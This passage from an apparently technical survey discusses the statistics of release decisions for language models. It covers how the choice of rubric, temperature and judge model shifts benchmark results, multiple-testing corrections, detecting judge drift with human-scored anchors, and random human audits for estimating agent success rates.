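The approval policies also need the ranking of the versions to stay fairly stable over time. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that online testing against bio-creep controls errors only if the data distribution stays the same. When Jean Feng and colleagues simulated versions whose ranking kept changing, their first policy ended with a sensitivity of 63%, while the original version would have had 77% without updates. They suggest that experts could review the software thoroughly every couple of years and leave only the updates in between to an automatic policy.

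## Other rubrics and a replaced judge

All the error limits so far hold for one declared measurement policy. A second team could declare a different rubric or judge, test the same candidate, and reach the opposite decision. Neither team would have made a statistical mistake, because they tested different null hypotheses.

### Fifteen policies on one benchmark

Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP*, using a benchmark of 253 exchanges between investors and Japanese companies. The tested model labels each company's answer on a five-point scale from strong refusal to strong commitment, and its label is correct if it matches the human one. Four models labelled every exchange under five rubrics and three temperature settings, which control how random a model's answers are. The rubrics here are instructions to the tested models, since the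 benchmark needs no judge.

One rubric had the models take words literally, so that "we will consider it" counts as a weak commitment, and another had them read the same phrase as a polite deflection. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same label under both rubrics for 70.0% of the exchanges, and Qwen3-235B, the most consistent model, did so for 83.4%. Most of the changes were between "weak commitment" and "neutral". Labels under a balanced rubric and a very short one also matched only 68% to 81% of the time, so the length of the instructions may matter as much as their content.

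Each combination of rubric and temperature is a separate policy. Chang and colleagues compared six pairs of models under each of 15 policies, running 90 paired tests of the null hypothesis that the two models are equally accurate under that policy. Without correction, 41 tests were significant at the 5% level. Five remained significant after Holm's correction and 17 under the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The table compares the results for one policy, the balanced rubric at temperature zero, with the tests that remained significant after Holm's correction.

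| Pair | Accuracy gap, balanced rubric | p-value, balanced rubric | Policies significant after Holm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and Qwen | 7.5 points | 0.012 | 2 of 15 |
| Claude and Gemini | 6.3 points | 0.040 | none |
| Claude and GPT-5.4 | 5.5 points | 0.080 | none |
| GPT-5.4 and Qwen | 2.0 points | 0.55 | 3 of 15 |
| Gemini and Qwen | 1.2 points | 0.71 | none |
| GPT-5.4 and Gemini | 0.8 points | 0.76 | none |

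GPT-5.4 and Qwen are nearly tied under the balanced rubric, but they differ significantly at all three temperatures under the rubric about polite deflection. Whether a team could report a difference would therefore depend on which of these rubrics it had declared. Chang and colleagues state that each rejection holds only for its own rubric and temperature. They also warn that the five rejections don't show that the models' ranking changes from policy to policy. To show that, a team would have to test whether the gap between the models differs from one policy to another, which is harder than finding a gap under one policy.

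When only the rubric changed, an average of 47% of model pairs swapped places in the ranking, close to the 50% expected for two unrelated rankings. When only the temperature changed, 12% swapped. Chang and colleagues give no margin of error for these figures, and some of the swaps must be noise, because three of the four models were almost tied.

### A 30% limit under three judges

Changing the judge can have a similar effect even when the tested model's answers stay the same. Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, describe a set of measures that use test prompts made from a published rulebook and a judge that decides whether each answer breaks the rule. One of their rulebooks is OpenAI's specification of how its models should behave. They saved the answers of several models, including OpenAI's older GPT-4o, and had two further judges mark a sample of them. For GPT-4o, 40 answers concerned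 strict rules in that specification.

| Judge | Violations found in 40 answers | Rate | Decision with a 30% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14 | 35.0% | block |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9 | 22.5% | release |
| GPT-5.4 | 17 | 42.5% | block |

The last column compares the observed rate directly with the limit. With only 40 answers, a gate that allowed for chance would make the same decision whichever judge it used. If the null hypothesis is that the model violates the rules at least 30% of the time, a 5% test releases the model only if the judge finds six violations or fewer. If the null is that the model meets the limit, the test blocks it only if the judge finds at least 18. Every judge's count fell between these thresholds.

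With 200 answers and the same violation rates, both gates' decisions would depend on the judge. The gate whose null hypothesis is "unsafe" would release the model only under the Gemini judge, where 45 violations give a p-value of about 1%. The gate whose null hypothesis is "safe" would block it only under the GPT-5.4 judge. Collecting more answers makes the result under each judge more certain but does not reduce the disagreement between the judges.

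The violation rate also depends on whether a team counts answers or rules. On the full set of prompts, the Claude judge found violations in 36% of GPT-4o's answers about strict rules. Each rule had up to four prompts, and GPT-4o broke 70.7% of the rules at least once.

Rhodes and Singer found that rankings were more stable than scores across judges. The two additional judges ranked seven models identically, and each differed from the original judge on the order of only one pair. But a model's compliance score changed by up to 0.22 between judges, on a scale from 0 to 1. Rhodes and Singer therefore recommend relying on the ranking and reporting each score with its range across judges.

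This is less reassuring for a gate that compares a candidate with its incumbent. The one pair that swapped places had scores only 0.02 apart, and successive versions of a model are often that close. A judge's strictness also doesn't always cancel out of a comparison. Switching from the Claude judge to the Gemini judge raised Gemma 2 9B's score by 0.11 and lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 0.09, changing the gap between them by 0.2.

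### Claims that cover several policies

A team can make a stronger claim by declaring several policies, $k = 1, \dots, K$, in advance. Under policy $k$, the null hypothesis is that the candidate is no better than the incumbent, and the test gives a p-value $p_k$.

The team can claim that the candidate is better under every policy on the list only if the largest p-value is at most $\alpha$. This is the same rule as for slices, and it needs no correction for the same reason. In the Japanese benchmark, four of the six pairs have a p-value of 8% or more under the balanced rubric at temperature zero, so for those four pairs a claim of a difference under every policy would fail.

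A claim about every policy on the list can fail because of the least sensitive policy alone. Chang and colleagues considered five ways of scoring accuracy, including accuracy on the worst-scoring label. The rarest label had only two examples, so this score could hardly ever show a reliable difference. Another score gave credit for answers at most one step off, and a model that always answered "weak commitment" would have scored 91%. They excluded both from the main ranking using criteria fixed in advance. A team that wants to make such a claim should screen its list in the same way before the results come in.

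The team needs to correct for testing $K$ policies before claiming that the candidate is better under at least one of them, for example by requiring the smallest p-value to be at most $\alpha/K$. Holm's procedure also identifies which policies support the claim. In a simulation by Messing, a developer who tried ten configurations and reported the best one gained an average of 0.26 points on a five-point scale. Averaging over three judges and five prompts reduced this gain by 46%, while using eight prompts with a single judge reduced it by only 12%. Being better under at least one policy is a weak reason to release a model. The same test is more useful when the null hypothesis is that the candidate is no worse, because the team can then block a candidate if any judge's scores give clear evidence of harm.

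A third possibility is to treat the declared policies as a sample and make a claim about the average over all policies of that kind. If all $K$ policies mark the same $n$ questions, the standard error of the average difference between the models is given by

$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{\sigma_P^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma_Q^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_{PQ}^2}{nK}.$$

$\sigma_P^2$ measures how much the true difference between the models varies from policy to policy, $\sigma_Q^2$ measures the variation between questions that is common to all policies, and $\sigma_{PQ}^2$ measures the variation specific to one policy on one question. Adding questions shrinks the last two terms but not the first.

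Suppose three judges mark the same 200 tasks. The candidate wins 30 disagreements and loses 12 under judge A, wins 26 and loses 14 under judge B, and wins 20 and loses 20 under judge C. The observed gains are 9, 6 and 0 percentage points, and the exact McNemar p-values are 0.4%, 4.0% and 56%. Suppose also that the judges' win and loss marks on individual tasks have a correlation of 0.6.

| Claim: the candidate is better | Calculation | p-value | Passes at 5%? |
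|---|---|---|---|
| under all three judges | largest of the three | 56% | no |
| under at least one of them | smallest, multiplied by 3 | 1.2% | yes |
| on average over these three | gain 5.0 points, standard error 2.7 | 3% | yes |
| on average over judges like these | gain 5.0 points, standard error 3.6 | 8% | no |

The last two rows differ in whether the claim covers only these three judges or also judges like them, just as a claim can cover only these questions or also questions like them. Averaging over three fixed judges leaves out $\sigma_P$, which is about 4.1 points in this example. With $\sigma_P$ included, the standard error would be 2.4 points even with unlimited tasks. The 8% is also too optimistic, because it treats $\sigma_P$ as known. With three judges, a 95% confidence interval for a standard deviation runs from about half the estimate to six times the estimate.

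Messing's study of safety classification shows that $\sigma_{PQ}^2$, the variance from judges disagreeing about particular answers, can matter most. Three judges marked 141 answers under five prompt wordings and three temperatures, eight times each. This disagreement made up 43.9% of the variance, and prompt wording about 4%. The judges broadly agreed on the overall share of safe answers but not on which borderline ones were safe. Adding either answers or judges reduces the effect of this disagreement. Ordinary 95% intervals, which ignored the choice of judge and prompt, contained the target value 80% of the time, compared with 93% for intervals that allowed for both. For ratings of political ideology, where judges differed in their average level, the ordinary intervals contained the target value only 49% of the time.

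A claim about "judges like these" also needs a population that the judges represent. Three models chosen for their popularity are not a random sample of any population, so a claim about only a declared list of judges is usually easier to defend.

### Replacing the judge

A policy can also change unintentionally, for instance when a provider updates the judge model. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three open models score the same machine learning research proposals, 220 for Qwen and Gemma and 300 for Mistral. They kept the prompts fixed and compared which proposals each version placed in the top 30%. To allow for random variation, they also had each version score the proposals a second time.

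| Judge | Average change in scores | Top 30% that changed | Excess over repeat scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 standard deviations more lenient | 37% | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter, not clearly different from zero | 39% | 35 points |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 14 points |

The average change can hide large changes in how individual proposals are judged. Gemma's average barely moved, but the new version was much stricter with weak proposals and more lenient with strong ones. It also separated sound proposals from flawed ones far better than the old version. Such a judge is an improvement, but a threshold set with the old judge has no guarantee under the new one.

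Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It wrote a specific justification for each, and its lists of defects still distinguished good proposals from bad. Rewording the prompt partly restored the spread of scores, and the problem did not appear when the model reviewed code. The judge, the prompt and the type of task therefore have to be tested together.

Zhang and Yang propose testing a new judge on examples of known quality before using it, with about 200 calls in total. If more than half of the scores are identical, or the judge can hardly distinguish sound examples from flawed ones, the team shouldn't use it. If switching judges changes the ranking of the examples more than rescoring them with the same judge does, the team should rescore everything or keep the old judge. If the scores have only shifted up or down overall, adjusting the threshold may be enough.

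They chose the cut-offs for these rules after seeing the data on the three open models, then applied the rules to two changes of commercial judge. When GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4, the rules called for an adjustment. In the larger pool, the adjustment reduced the share of proposals that the two judges placed on opposite sides of the threshold from 33% to 19%.

The judge-based test described earlier handles a replacement more directly. The human labels in the calibration set remain valid, so if the team knows that the judge has changed, it can have the new judge mark the same answers and recalculate the threshold from the new judge's error rates.

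### Telling a changed judge from a changed system

Suppose a judge scores a product's answers every day and the scores begin to fall. The product may have got worse, or the provider may have changed the judge without notice. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) distinguishes these causes using anchors, a fixed set of answers that people have already scored. The current judge scores an anchor at regular intervals. The product can't affect these answers, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human ones changes, the judge must have changed.

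Li tests for such a change with an e-process of the kind used in PACE. With all scores between 0 and 1, the gap on an anchor becomes

$$g_i = \frac{\text{judge's score} - \text{human score} + 1}{2},$$

and each anchor multiplies the wealth by $1 \pm \lambda\,(g_0 - g_i)$, where $g_0$ is the average gap at the start and $\lambda$ the stake. The plus sign bets that the judge has become harsher and the minus sign that it has become more lenient. If the judge is unchanged, the expected factor is 1. With five scoring criteria and two directions there are ten bets, so a 10% error limit requires one of them to reach a wealth of 100.

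A separate e-process monitors the product's scores. If only this e-process raises an alarm, the method attributes the change to the system. If the anchors trigger an alarm before the product alarm, or within a set number of items after it (the guard window), the method attributes the change to the judge.

When only the product has changed, the method wrongly attributes the change to the judge with probability at most 10%, whatever the guard window. The opposite mistake, attributing a change in the judge to the product, has no such limit. It happens when the product alarm comes first and the anchors don't raise an alarm within the guard window, so its probability depends on how many anchors the team uses and how often. Li claims a 10% limit for this mistake too, in the conclusion, but the paper's propositions don't support it.

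Li tested the method on scores for chatbot answers and for summaries, using a judge that received a stricter prompt partway through. The table shows how many of 120 runs wrongly blamed the system, with 200 anchors and one anchor for every five items.

| Guard window | Chatbot answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 50 items | 29 | 5 |
| 150 items | 18 | 1 |
| 300 items | 10 | 0 |

The judge became harsher on summaries than on chatbot answers, so the anchors detected the change sooner. The method attributed an artificial change in the judge to the system in 48 of 60 runs when it used only 50 anchors, a rate of one anchor per 20 items and a guard window of 50.

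In half of the 120 runs the product had also got worse, and Li still counted "judge" as the correct verdict. So a team that receives this verdict can't assume the product is fine. It should check the new judge against human labels and then score the product again.

Li also tested a real version change in the judge, from Gemini 3.1 Pro to the more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash. With 200 anchors, the method detected the change in all 60 runs on chatbot answers, typically after about 500 items, and in 50 of 60 runs on summaries. With 50 anchors, it detected the change in only four of 60 runs on each. For a release gate, a shift toward leniency is more dangerous than a shift toward strictness, because a lenient judge hides failures and the product monitor, which detects only falling scores, raises no alarm. By comparison, a common method that repeats an ordinary test on recent anchors raised false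 alarms on 75% of the streams of chatbot answers in which nothing had changed.

The 10% limit requires the unchanged judge's average gap to equal $g_0$ exactly, which it does if the judge always gives the same score to the same text. If its scores vary from run to run, the starting average will be slightly off, and over a long enough stream this error could cause the test to falsely signal a change. The anchors can also become outdated if people's standards change, and they are slow to show a change in the judge that affects only one topic.

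### Error rates measured on another agent

Even a judge that never changes can have different error rates on different systems. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) examines what happens when a team corrects one agent's results with error rates measured on another. A judge that marks agents reads the whole run, including the actions and tool calls, and may make more mistakes on long runs. If so, it will misjudge an agent that produces longer runs more often, even if it can't identify the agent.

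Let $s_0$ be the measured share of successful runs that the judge recognises as successes, and $t_0$ the measured share of failed runs that it recognises as failures. If the agent's true success rate is $\theta$ and the judge's rates for that agent are $s$ and $t$, the corrected success rate is off by

$$\frac{\theta\,(s - s_0) + (1-\theta)\,(t_0 - t)}{s_0 + t_0 - 1}.$$

Suppose both rates were 90% on the incumbent, which succeeds on 60% of tasks. The candidate succeeds on 55%, and its failures are harder to spot, so the judge recognises only 70% of them. The candidate's corrected success rate is then 66%, which is too high by $0.45 \times 0.2/0.8$, or 11 points, and a team would release it as an improvement. More human labels from the incumbent would only make the team more confident in the wrong result. Asking the judge several times and taking the majority verdict may not help either,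 because it makes the judge more consistently wrong on runs that it usually misjudges.

Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of three judges on web agents, in which the judges recognised 84% to 88% of successes on the shortest third of runs but only 18% to 48% on the longest third. Ameur and colleagues did not repeat that analysis, and they note that it doesn't show that length itself caused the drop. Rhodes and Singer found a similar difference between models. Their judges agreed with each other on about 84% of the Claude models' answers but only 64% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's.

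In a partly simulated benchmark with four agents, Ameur and colleagues applied the usual correction with the judge's average error rates known exactly. The corrected success rate was off by as much as 24.5 points, and the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 1.6% of the time. The correction never ranked the four agents correctly in 250 attempts. They built the benchmark to have this problem, so the results show how large the error can be, not how large it usually is.

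One remedy is to measure the error rates separately for different kinds of runs, but this needs many human labels. When runs were divided into 48 combinations of run length, task type and amount of tool use, 600 labels covered only 21% of the runs adequately, and 4,800 covered 80%. Where no labels exist, Ameur and colleagues advise reporting a range of possible success rates. In one of their examples, the range was 44.5% to 64.5%, which is too wide for most release decisions.

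They recommend a random audit of each agent's own runs instead. People label a random sample, and the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[m_i + \frac{R_i}{\varphi_i}\,(Y_i - m_i)\right].$$

Here $m_i$ is the chance of success predicted from the judge's verdict and the run's features, $\varphi_i$ is the probability that people label the run, $R_i$ is 1 if they do and 0 otherwise, and $Y_i$ is their label. Suppose the average prediction for 1,000 of the candidate's runs is 66%. People label 120 of these runs, and their labels average 11 points lower than the predictions for the same 120. The estimate is then 55%, which is the candidate's true success rate.

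The estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, as long as the human labels are right and no prediction uses the run's own label. In the four-agent benchmark, the audited estimates were off by less than 0.3 points on average, and their 95% intervals contained the true value 94% to 95% of the time. In the test with 48 kinds of runs, labelling 12% of each agent's runs gave an average error of about 2 points. Ameur and colleagues don't say how many runs that was, so it is unclear whether the audit needed fewer labels than the alternative. In the example with 120 labels, the standard error would be about 4 points, too large to establish a 5-point loss reliably.

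A random audit also keeps the estimate unbiased if the judge changes unnoticed, though the estimate may become less precise. However, every candidate needs new human labels, so a team that planned to save money by labelling one calibration set and using it for many models would lose most of that saving.
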